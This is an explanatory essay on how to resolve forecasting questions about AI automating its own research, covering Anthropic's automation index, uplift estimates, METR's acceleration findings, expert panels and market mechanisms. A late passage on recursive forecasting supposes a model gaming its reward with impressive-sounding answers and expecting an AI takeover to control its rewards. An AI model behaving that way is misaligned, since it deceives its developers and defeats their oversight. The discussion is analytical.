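The share of code that companies say AI writes has risen quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (added to its shared codebase) in May 2026, up from low single digits in early 2025. The Decoder put the figure at over 90% in its headline about the essay. A question with a 90% threshold that accepted "credible reporting" could therefore resolve Yes or No depending on which of the two the adjudicator read.

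Figures from different companies may not measure the same thing. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. A question that compares Google with Anthropic would have to specify whether it treats "new" and "merged" code as the same, and whether a line that AI drafted and a person rewrote counts as AI-generated.

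Even a perfectly measured share of code is weak evidence of how much faster research goes. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the research speed-up from an eightfold rise in code output that Anthropic had reported. The answer depends on how coding fits in with the rest of the job. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, AI that made coding instantaneous would only double the number of projects the researcher could finish and the amount of code they would produce.

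An eightfold rise is impossible under those assumptions, so at least one of them must be wrong. AI may have sped up the other half of the job too, which would mean a large gain in research. Or researchers may write much more code per project because code now takes less effort to write, so the gain could be small. One reader described the second pattern, in which a team tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often. Kwa acknowledges that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

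### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic also introduced a prototype index meant to measure AI's share of the whole research process, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

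Anthropic used its own models to rate internal work records, including Slack messages, on the scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

This is much closer to what forecasters want to know than a share of code, but the 26% could mean different things depending on the unit of work. Suppose Claude leads 26 tasks that would each take a person an hour, and people lead 74 tasks that each take ten hours. Claude then leads 26% of the tasks but only 26 / (26 + 740), or about 3%, of the hours. Claude can also raise its share by doing extra work that nobody would have paid a person to do. There could be a lot of this extra work, since about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August on Anthropic's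 most-used internal platform.

The ratings may be wrong. If the rating model recognised 90% of the work that Claude led and wrongly counted 10% of the rest as Claude-led, it would report a true share of 20% as 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. The February figure makes an error that large less likely, because a model that wrongly counted 10% of ordinary work would have reported about 10% then, not under 1%. But by August there was presumably more work just short of AL4, which is easier to misrate. If Anthropic used a newer model for the later ratings, that change could also explain part of the rise.

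Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. It also suggests that other companies publish comparable measurements. For the index to work as a resolution source, Anthropic would need to do a few things:

- Publish the rating instructions and the unit of work, and keep both fixed for the life of the question.
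- Have people outside the company rate a random sample of the same records, and report how often they agree with Claude.
- Rate some of the old records again whenever the rating model changes, so that readers can separate a change in the work from a change in the rater.
- Commit to publication dates, which would let question writers set a deadline.

Outside raters would need access to confidential records. They may be able to get it, since Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators who would monitor metrics like this one. The index is only a prototype, so the question writer would still need a fallback rule in case it stops or changes.

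The index can also change for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies coordinate to slow AI development, so whether Claude leads 50% of the work by a given date depends partly on policy.

### Estimates of uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up work, so an uplift of 2× means people get twice as much done in the same time. The best way to measure it is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose the tasks on which people may use AI, then compare how long the two groups of tasks take. In METR's trial, experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when they were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025.

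A later METR study found a speed-up of 1.04× to 1.2×. METR thinks these figures are too low because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less likely to join a study that required them to do some of their work without it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, weighed this result against other evidence in 2026 and settled on about 2× for coding. He treated 1.04× as something like a lower bound. The table shows how the main estimates he considered would resolve a question on whether uplift had reached at least 2×:

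| Estimate | Uplift | What it covers | At least 2×? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of METR's later study | 1.04× | Coding | No |
| Ryan Greenblatt's estimate | 1.7× | All AI research labour | No |
| Kokotajlo's own estimate | 2× | Coding | Yes, just |
| Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 4× (geometric mean) | Coding | Yes |

If the question had asked for *more than* 2×, Kokotajlo's estimate would have meant No.

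Greenblatt's figure covers more of the job than the others, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with them. If coding makes up a share f of the work and AI speeds up only coding, by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by:

overall uplift = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

With f = 55% and s = 4, this comes to 1 / (0.45 + 0.1375), or 1.7×. Anthropic's staff could be right about coding and Greenblatt right about research labour as a whole, but a question about "AI uplift" would resolve differently depending on which figure it used. Research itself would probably speed up by less than 1.7×, because researchers would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

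The low and high estimates for coding do conflict, and Kokotajlo's forecasting method shows how much this matters. He assumes that the part of uplift above 1 doubles every five months. If uplift is U today, after t months it will be:

uplift = 1 + (U − 1) × 2^(t / 5)

AI would take about 23 months to reach 2× if it starts from 1.04×, but would have passed 2× about eight months ago if it is now at 4×. The two resolution dates are therefore 31 months apart, and the gap would be the same for any other threshold, including the 20× that Kokotajlo associates with replacing all of a company's human programmers.

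Staff surveys are the easiest way to get a number, which may be why companies use them so much, but their results are very sensitive to wording. The summary site gentic.news describes a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, whose median estimate was about 4× as much *output* with Claude Mythos Preview. Someone whose output quadruples may be doing many extra tasks of little value.

The method of averaging can also affect how a question resolves. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noted that the document accompanying Claude Opus 4.6 reported individual speed-ups from 30% to 700%, or 1.3× to 8×. If two people gave those answers, their arithmetic mean would be 4.65× and their geometric mean about 3.2×. A question with a threshold of 4× would resolve Yes using the arithmetic mean and No using the geometric mean.

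METR objected to the sample size and the coarse questions of the survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. By October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree.

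### When the threshold is a doubling of progress

Another approach is to measure how fast the models improve rather than how fast people work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. If such an index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9.

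METR estimated that the pace of progress in Anthropic's models had increased by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and summarized this as the pace having roughly doubled. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A question asking whether the pace had doubled would resolve No if judged by the measured 1.9, but probably Yes if judged by the summary.

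The measured figure also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR got a higher number because it included unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. The figure for Anthropic's models alone may be higher because the index understated its earlier models, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

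Forecasters who care about AI's contribution need to separate it from other causes of the acceleration. METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI. If the pace exactly doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, then AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.8. In that case, "Has AI doubled progress?" would resolve No, even though "Has progress doubled?" would resolve Yes.

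This distinction has already mattered, because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of progress. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less definite in a confidential version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. Using figures from the confidential version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

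An adjudicator with the public report would have resolved a question about a doubling as No, while one with the private report would have had good reason to leave it open. METR read both and disagreed with the public version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic declared three months after its August report that it had met the threshold, so the No might have been wrong when given, or right for only a few weeks.

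The evidence isn't good enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the choice of analysis would largely decide a question with a threshold of 2. A question writer could avoid this by asking for a number and letting forecasters give a range. If the question has to be binary, it could require the whole confidence interval to lie above the threshold. With METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a question about a doubling would then clearly resolve No, although the rule would delay a Yes until well after the doubling had probably happened.

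### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* included predictions for uplift and several other quantities, and AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, has graded the ones for 2025. It compared how far each quantity had moved with how far the scenario predicted it would move by the same date. A value of 1 means the quantity moved as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. Overall, progress was about 65% of the predicted pace.

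The result depends somewhat on how the graders combine the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the graders averaged within each category and then across categories. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In a later grading in 2026, they put the pace at roughly 70–90%.

Even a numerical prediction could get two different grades. Actual progress on coding time horizons was 0.66 times as fast as the originally published curve predicted, but that curve contained an error. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a corrected curve from the same model predicted. An adjudicator would have to decide whether the forecast was the published graph or the model that was supposed to produce it.

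Uplift came out behind schedule because the authors had lowered their estimate of what it was in early 2025, when the scenario begins. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario.

Suppose uplift in early 2025 was first estimated at 1.2× and later revised to 1.05×, while uplift at the end of the year was estimated at 1.2×. A question on whether uplift rose by at least 0.1 during 2025 would resolve No using the original starting estimate and Yes using the revised one. The difference would come from the revision, not from anything that happened in the second half of 2025. There wasn't the same doubt about the starting point for OpenAI's annualised revenue, which the scenario put at $18 billion and which reached about $20 billion.

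The authors graded their own forecast, but their revision made it look worse, so it would be hard to accuse them of favouring themselves. Estimates of uplift at different dates aren't independent, which makes them difficult to compare. If new evidence shows that people overestimated AI's help in the past, the adjudicator has to revise the estimates for both dates or the comparison is meaningless. A question can require that both estimates be made with the same method when it resolves. It could instead resolve on whatever estimate a named source publishes by the deadline, which is simpler, but forecasters would then be predicting the source's opinion.

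### Forecasting the effects of faster research

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on what would follow if AI could do AI research. METR reports 18 participants, eight specialists in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general forecasting questions. The main question was whether AI progress would at least triple in speed before 2029.

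The survey measured progress by effective compute. This is how much computing power a developer would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's methods. If the newer model used twice as much computing power and its methods were twice as efficient, effective compute grew fourfold. The question would resolve Yes if, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute grew by at least as large a factor as in the six years from 2018 to 2024:

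E(t + 2 years) / E(t) ≥ E(2024) / E(2018)

"Three times as fast" is a very demanding standard because growth compounds. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, it would have grown a millionfold. Matching that in two years would take a thousandfold increase each year. METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic isn't directly comparable, since it compares the past year with 2024 and 2025 and uses benchmark scores.

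The specialists gave a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. Both groups then estimated how their answers would change if AI turned out to have certain abilities. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the specialists' median would barely change, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' would rise to 18%. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, partly because many already expected this to happen by 2027. The specialists thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

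With so few participants, one or two different answers could have moved these medians noticeably. METR calls the results only suggestive, and some participants seem to have understood the carefully written definitions differently.

The survey also asked about effects far outside AI companies, such as global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The specialists' median probabilities were above 18% for all four extreme events, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The gap remained when forecasts assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. Published energy statistics could settle the energy questions with little argument, but the answer could be No even if AI were doing all AI research, because power stations might still take years to build.

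The acceleration question is more directly about research but much harder to resolve. No single benchmark can compare models as different as those of 2018 and 2028, so the definition relies on a panel of experts, which METR describes as theoretical, to judge the models' economic value.

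## Named judges, expert panels and forecasters as the source of the answer

METR's acceleration question relied on a hypothetical panel of experts. Other writers of questions about automated research have appointed real judges or asked forecasters to predict what a real panel will think. Judges can consider what precise criteria leave out, but they can also be wrong, biased or unavailable when the question is due to be resolved.

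### The ten-instruction test

Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* is tied to a $1,000 bet between the market's creator and Geby Jaff, the founder of Archivara. Three judges are to review the top 20 AI research papers published in December 2026. Jaff, who bet on Yes, wins if the judges rule that AI agents produced at least ten of the papers almost unaided.

A paper qualifies if a person gave an agent a single high-level goal and the agent then did everything from the literature review to the write-up. The person may only approve, reject or slightly redirect the work at natural checkpoints. The "key test" is whether the person's whole hands-on contribution could be condensed into fewer than ten short instructions. In the creator's example, someone asks an agent how a certain type of model improves with scale on coding tasks, leaves it to work, and returns hours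 later to results and a draft paper. They then ask the agent to try maths as well, and it starts work again. A paper doesn't qualify if its author kept catching the AI's errors and redesigning experiments, even if the AI did 80% of the typing.

This test comes closer than a benchmark score to measuring whether AI can replace a researcher, because it covers whole research projects that people thought worth publishing. Limiting it to top papers also means that thousands of bad AI-written papers wouldn't settle the bet.

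In March 2026, when the market stood at 11%, two of the three judges were still listed as "TBD" and the creator hadn't defined "top 20". Citations won't help the judges much, because papers from December will have had little time to collect any by June. The judges could go by downloads, attention on social media or their own taste, but a list based on attention might favour papers that are famous because an AI wrote them. The dates also don't match the title, since research that became autonomous in February 2027 would come too late for a bet about December's papers.

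The key test also allows more human help than it appears to. A researcher could send an agent 60 messages over three weeks, most of them about dead ends, and then condense everything that mattered into eight instructions. A judge who applied only the key test would accept this project, even though the other rules exclude projects with dozens of back-and-forth iterations. The opening goal can also contain much of the insight. The creator's example of a goal is "Can narrow finetuning produce broadly misaligned LLMs?", that is, whether training a language model on one narrow task can make it behave badly in general. Thinking of that question was arguably the hardest part of the research, but supplying it would use only one instruction.

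Getting evidence may be the judges' biggest problem. Researchers rarely publish the prompts they gave an AI, so the judges would have to ask for them. Some researchers will refuse, and some work for companies that won't let them answer. Those who do answer may understate the AI's part to keep the credit, or overstate it if they sell AI agents.

Suppose the judges accept a paper only if its authors prove that it qualifies, and each qualifying paper has a 50% chance of coming with that proof. Even if 16 of the 20 papers qualified, the chance that at least ten came with proof would be only about 23%, so Jaff could be right about AI and still lose $1,000.

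### How often a panel gets it wrong

Three judges should do better than one. If each judge is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For judges who are right 80% of the time, this comes to 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%.

The gain disappears if all three judges make the same mistakes, such as trusting a misleading statement in a paper's acknowledgements, because the majority is then right only as often as a single judge. In practice, some papers will be easy to judge and others deceptive. Suppose each judge is right 95% of the time on four-fifths of the papers and 20% of the time on the rest, which still averages 80%. The majority would be right on 99.3% of the easy papers but only 10.4% of the deceptive ones, or 81.5% overall. A larger panel would do even worse on the deceptive papers, because a majority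 would be more likely to make the common mistake.

Errors on individual papers can also change the result of the bet. Three independent judges, each 80% accurate, would together misjudge about 10% of papers. If eight papers truly qualified, the judges would accept on average 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 of them, plus 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 that didn't qualify. The average total of 8.4 is below ten, but chance would bring the total to ten or more about 19% of the time.

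| Papers that truly qualify | Correct outcome | Chance of a Yes resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No | 3% |
| 8 | No | 19% |
| 10 | Yes | 66% |
| 12 | Yes | 94% |

These figures assume that mistakes about different papers are independent, which is optimistic. For instance, a wrong decision by the judges about whether pasting an error message into a chat counts as an instruction could affect half the papers at once.

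The creator also hasn't specified how to combine the votes. Suppose one judge accepts papers 1 to 10, another accepts papers 1 to 5 and 11 to 15, and the third accepts none. The bet resolves Yes if each judge votes on the overall outcome, because two of the three each found ten qualifying papers. But it resolves No if the judges vote paper by paper, because only papers 1 to 5 have a majority. The bettors could discover problems like this with little effort by having the judges rule on a few papers from an earlier month and publish their reasons.

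### One person with the final say

Most questions have a single adjudicator, who is cheaper and faster than a panel. Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project adjudicates AI Digest's yearly forecasting survey. The 2026 rules, which Manifold reproduces, make him "responsible for final judgment on resolution decisions".

The rules also give Lifland some explicit discretion. If a company releases a model in 2026 but nobody tests it until 2027, he may count the score as long as the delay gave the model no unfair advantage. For instance, the software used to run it should have been available in 2026. A fixed rule would be easier to forecast than Lifland's judgment, but it would either exclude a model released on 30 December or include one that benefited from a year of better tools.

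To guard against a conflict of interest, Lifland committed to staying anonymous on the 2025 leaderboard. He explains in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he did this because he made the resolution decisions and chose the scoring method. Three of his colleagues appeared under their own names, with Jonas Vollmer 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st.

Because Lifland is anonymous, he can't win public credit through his own rulings, but he still has an interest in how his colleagues do. AI Futures Project is known for predicting fast progress, so its reputation depends partly on rulings like his. There is no sign that he favoured anyone. Relative to other forecasters, Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench and Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, in each case because they had expected a higher score than the organisers accepted.

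The simplest safeguard is for the judge not to forecast or bet. Where that isn't practical, the judge can declare any interests before people submit forecasts, publish reasons for close decisions, and hand a question to someone else when a colleague or employer has a lot at stake. In the Jaff bet, the creator has $1,000 on No, trades the market and will resolve it. The creator has promised to follow the judges' votes, which removes most of the conflict, but the choice of judges and papers could still decide the result, so Jaff needs an equal say in both.

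Excluding everyone with an interest in the outcome may leave judges who can't tell a good paper from a bad one. The people who know enough to judge whether a machine has done AI research mostly work in the field, and many own shares in AI companies or have made public predictions.

### Resolution councils

Resolution councils are meant for questions with no obvious resolution source. In *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Sempere proposes that a council estimate quantities such as the computing power used in the largest AI training run by a given year and the Chinese government's spending on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. Sempere expects that China will probably not disclose its spending, so the council would have to make a good-faith guess. A council judging research inside a secretive AI company would probably have to do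 the same.

The list gives the council a useful way to measure how much labour has been automated since 2023. The council would take all the hours people worked that year and estimate how many fewer they would now need to produce the same output, or a close substitute. Sempere's example is secretarial work in 1960, about 95% of which might now be automated because people draft their own emails instead of dictating letters. By the same measure, if AI research experiments that took a laboratory's staff 1,000 hours in 2023 now took 200, AI and other tools would have automated 80% of that work. That figure would be the same even if the laboratory had hired more researchers to do new things, so this definition avoids the main weakness of headcounts. But Sempere warns that resolving such a question might take a small research project.

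A council can also judge whether AI could do something that nobody has tried. One question written with a council in mind was whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a school maths exam by 2021. It would resolve Yes if there was a credible report of such a score, or if a council judged that a competent laboratory could very probably have built such a system. The same wording would avoid a false No if AI could replace a researcher but no company had tested it.

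A forecasting platform uses the *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request* form to describe the question it wants settled and name someone responsible for it. The council promises to say within a week whether it can take the question and when it could resolve it. A platform would need that agreement before opening the question for forecasts, because naming the council doesn't make a question easier to resolve if the council later declines it.

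A council helps only if it will know more than the forecasters did. Sempere makes this point about a question on the risk of human extinction from a single large training run. A council could give a number, but it "wouldn't necessarily have more information than other forecasters", which would rather defeat the purpose of asking it. Automated research suits a council better because evidence should accumulate. A council that meets in 2030 will probably know more about the laboratories of 2028 than anyone did at the time, especially if some of its members have worked as evaluators inside them. But if the companies have published nothing by then, the council may have to guess, and forecasters will have spent two years trying to predict that guess.

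### When a majority of experts defines the outcome

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a panel to decide when AGI exists. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
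- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

Nobody could test a system in every such occupation, so the question is whether a majority of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. If it happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

People who quote 2050 as the experts' date for AGI leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. Multiplying the medians (0.8 × 0.25 for 2039, for example) gives a rough unconditional forecast of a 20% chance of agreement by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

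Majority rule turns a gradual change into a single date. Panelists will have different standards for outperforming a professional, and the question resolves when the median panelist is convinced that AI has done so. Adding more people of the same kind wouldn't change that date much, but a different mix of people could. A panel of economists might want to see effects on employment before agreeing, while AI researchers might be satisfied by what a system can do on their own computers.

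The panel's membership is a serious problem for a question that runs until 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey, and few of today's panelists will still be working in 2065. The institute would have to replace the panel repeatedly, and its choice of replacements could change the answer by years. Some experts who forecast the outcome may also vote on it later. They would have useful knowledge of how the panel thinks, but they could also vote for the answer they had forecast.

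Another LEAP question asked what percentage of panelists would decide, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had best matched a slow, moderate or rapid scenario. The answers were forecasts about the panel, which are easy to mistake for forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported them as the probabilities of each scenario, then corrected the wording after criticism.

Suppose one forecaster is sure that progress will be borderline, with 75% of panelists choosing "moderate" and 25% choosing "rapid". Another thinks there is a 25% chance that progress will be so clearly rapid that every panelist chooses "rapid", and a 75% chance that none do. Both would answer 25% for "rapid". A question that asks for the probability of a majority, as the AGI question does, would distinguish them, because the first forecaster would give a majority for "rapid" a 0% chance and the second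 would give it 25%.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Instead of appointing a judge, an organiser can score forecasters against one another. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose doing this for questions that nobody will be able to resolve, or not for decades. It works as follows:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with excellent track records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate.
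2. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team.
3. The organiser pays each forecaster according to how close they came, and treats the teams' forecasts as the answer to the question.

If f is someone's forecast and m is the other team's median, the payment can take the form:

payment = A − B(f − m)²

The organiser sets the amounts A and B. A forecaster earns the most, on average, by reporting what she expects m to be. She therefore has a reason to be honest if she believes the other team will try to get the right answer and is likely to succeed. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the true answer as a "Schelling point", meaning one that people settle on because they expect everyone else to.

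Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can settle on an answer other than the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. If they win a prize only when all three agree, each of these answers is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. The first two answers stop being stable if one forecaster always does the serious work, the others know that somebody will, and everyone who does the work expects the others to reach the same answer.

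Honesty is harder to reward when forecasters have private information, because a forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't will earn more by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

That remedy works for an obscure article but not for a company secret. If each outsider has a 0.1% chance of learning the secret, there is about a 95% chance that none of 50 will. Under reciprocal scoring, an employee who is 90% sure that her company has automated its research, but expects the other team's median to be 30%, would score best by forecasting close to 30%. The method would therefore discourage the best-informed person from sharing what she knows.

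Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that did have answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One randomly assigned group competed to match the real outcomes, another to match a panel of superforecasters, and a third could win only by lottery. On a scale where lower is better, the groups' median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, so predicting superforecasters worked about as well as predicting events. On another measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group predicting superforecasters did slightly worse.

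The result is encouraging, but the superforecasters were competing for a prize for matching the real outcomes, so the participants had good reason to expect the panel to make an honest effort. On a question about automated research that nobody can check, the participants and the panel would each be predicting the other's answers.

The other study came closer to that situation. Two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020, and how 13 possible policies would change the number. The teams largely agreed on which policies would save the most lives, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the reported total was just under 379,000. If the other team's median was also about 280,000, a forecaster who had predicted 379,000 would have been paid less than teammates who predicted 280,000,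 even though her forecast was more accurate.

The forecasters gave a range, and 379,000 was near its 75th percentile, so the error wasn't extreme. Most of them also seem to have been honest. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the others estimated that their forecasts differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. But honest forecasters who read the same reports can still agree on the same wrong number.

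In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios and for identifying the most informative questions and explanations. The second use seems promising here. Forecasters could compete to predict which evidence would most persuade their peers that AI had automated research, which would help question writers choose a resolution source.

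### Markets that end at random

If nobody could establish the truth, a market on automated research could pay out on its own closing price, but traders would then have no reason to care about the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a bubble with no fundamental value, since a share is worth only what the last trader will pay. Researchers once settled a market on scientific replications this way because the replications took much longer than planned. The market had predicted 75% of replication outcomes correctly, but its traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so its record doesn't show that the method works.

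Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a more careful version. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds a new one and leaves. After every forecast, the market ends with a small probability α, so nobody knows who will be last. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else is paid for moving the forecast closer to the final one:

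payment = r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

Here q₀ is the previous forecast, q is the forecaster's own and r is the final one. If Ana raises the forecast from 50% to 70% and the market ends at 80%, she earns 0.8 × ln(0.7 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.3 / 0.5) = 0.17. If the market ends at 40%, she loses 0.17. Someone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, so forecasters can't make money by all agreeing on an arbitrary number.

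Ana might still try to mislead later forecasters. The score rewards confident agreement, so she could gain by exaggerating if they followed her. The flat fee for the last k forecasters is meant to prevent this. Everyone who is scored has at least k people after them, whose fresh evidence gradually outweighs the exaggeration.

The number of people needed depends on how good their evidence is. Suppose each forecaster privately sees one piece of evidence that points the right way with probability p. By the bound that Srinivasan and colleagues derive, the gap between Ana's own belief and the final forecast she expects is at most:

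gap ≤ ¼ × (p / (1 − p) − (1 − p) / p) × (2√(p(1 − p)))ᵏ

Keeping the gap below one percentage point takes 21 later forecasters if p is 80% and 149 if p is 60%. An organiser who wanted an average of 79 scored forecasters and 21 on the flat fee would set α to 1 / (79 + 21), or 1%.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with enough forecasters, honesty is each person's best strategy as long as everyone else is honest. They assume that forecasters are rational, have the same prior beliefs and have evidence that is independent once the true answer is fixed. They leave testing the market on real people to future work and note that experiments with related methods have had mixed results.

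The independence assumption would be hard to meet for automated research. Outsiders mostly read the same company reports, so 21 forecasters may share a single piece of evidence. If Anthropic's R&D Automation Index overstated how much of the company's research Claude leads, honest forecasters could all guess too high, and the market would pay them for moving towards the inflated final forecast. A sceptic who found the flaw could correct the forecast only if later forecasters understood the reason for the change, and in this market they see numbers without explanations.

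### Forecasting the next forecast

AI models could make long-range forecasts too, but developers usually reward them soon after they answer, when the outcome is still unknown. A model that optimizes only for its immediate reward might produce an answer that sounds impressive rather than one likely to be right. In *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal on Redwood Research's blog, Arun suggests dividing a long forecast into short steps.

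In Arun's example, the developer wants a forecast in August of an election on 7 November. On 7 August, the model predicts what it will say on 7 September about the forecast it will make on 7 October. In September, it predicts its October forecast, and the developer rewards the August answer according to how close it was. In October, it forecasts the election itself, which settles the reward for September's answer. The election result settles October's. If the reward is based on squared error, each step has the form:

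reward at step t = −(forecast at t − forecast at t + 1)²

At the last step, the forecast is scored against the actual outcome instead of the next forecast. This gives the model a reason to be honest at that step, and honesty is also its best strategy at earlier steps if it expects its later forecasts to be honest. Without the outcome, Arun notes, the model could give any forecast as long as it kept repeating it. Recursive forecasting therefore still requires the question to be resolved, but it lets the developer reward forecasts before then.

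A shared bias can build up along the chain. If the model adds three percentage points of optimism at every step and predicts that its later forecasts will do the same, four steps would make the first forecast 12 points too high. Arun calculates that the bias grows linearly under a Brier score but exponentially under a logarithmic one. Training should reduce the bias, because each biased answer gets a lower reward when the next one arrives.

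The model also has to believe that the developer will follow through, and the developer must still control the rewards at the end. Arun wouldn't rely on the method to forecast whether AI will take over, because a model might expect the AI that took over to hand out the later rewards. Forecasts can also influence the outcome. In another of his examples, several AI companies ask a model whether their competitors will stay cautious. It predicts that they won't, so each company speeds up for fear of being left behind, and the forecast turns out to be accurate.

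A model's final reward on a question about automated research would depend on whoever resolved it. A well-trained model, like a human forecaster, would therefore predict how the question would be resolved, rather than whether the event had happened, even if it had worked out that a company had secretly automated its research.

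## Disputed, reworded and annulled questions

Forecasters who want a good score have to predict how the adjudicator will rule, so they also need to know who can overrule the adjudicator, which varies a lot between platforms. This knowledge matters most for events such as OpenAI's announcement of an "automated research intern", where reasonable people can disagree about whether the same criteria have been met.

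### Who can overrule whom

| Venue | Who decides first | Who can overrule them | What an unhappy forecaster can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Administrators, or a Resolution Council on a few questions | Administrators can reverse their own decisions | Tag the administrators in a comment |
| Manifold | The market's creator | Moderators, in clear cases only | Appeal to the creator or a moderator |
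| Polymarket (international version) | Anyone who posts a bond | Token holders, after two challenges | Post a matching bond |
| Kalshi | Kalshi's markets team | Kalshi's Outcome Review Committee | Write to Kalshi, or complain in public |

Metaculus will re-resolve a question if the original resolution was wrong given the information available at the time. Some questions are written to allow this, for example by resolving on an early election call and re-resolving if the final count differs. A complaint about unclear criteria needs stronger evidence if nobody raised the problem while the question was open. This encourages people to read the criteria early, but it disadvantages anyone who notices an ambiguous word only after an unexpected event.

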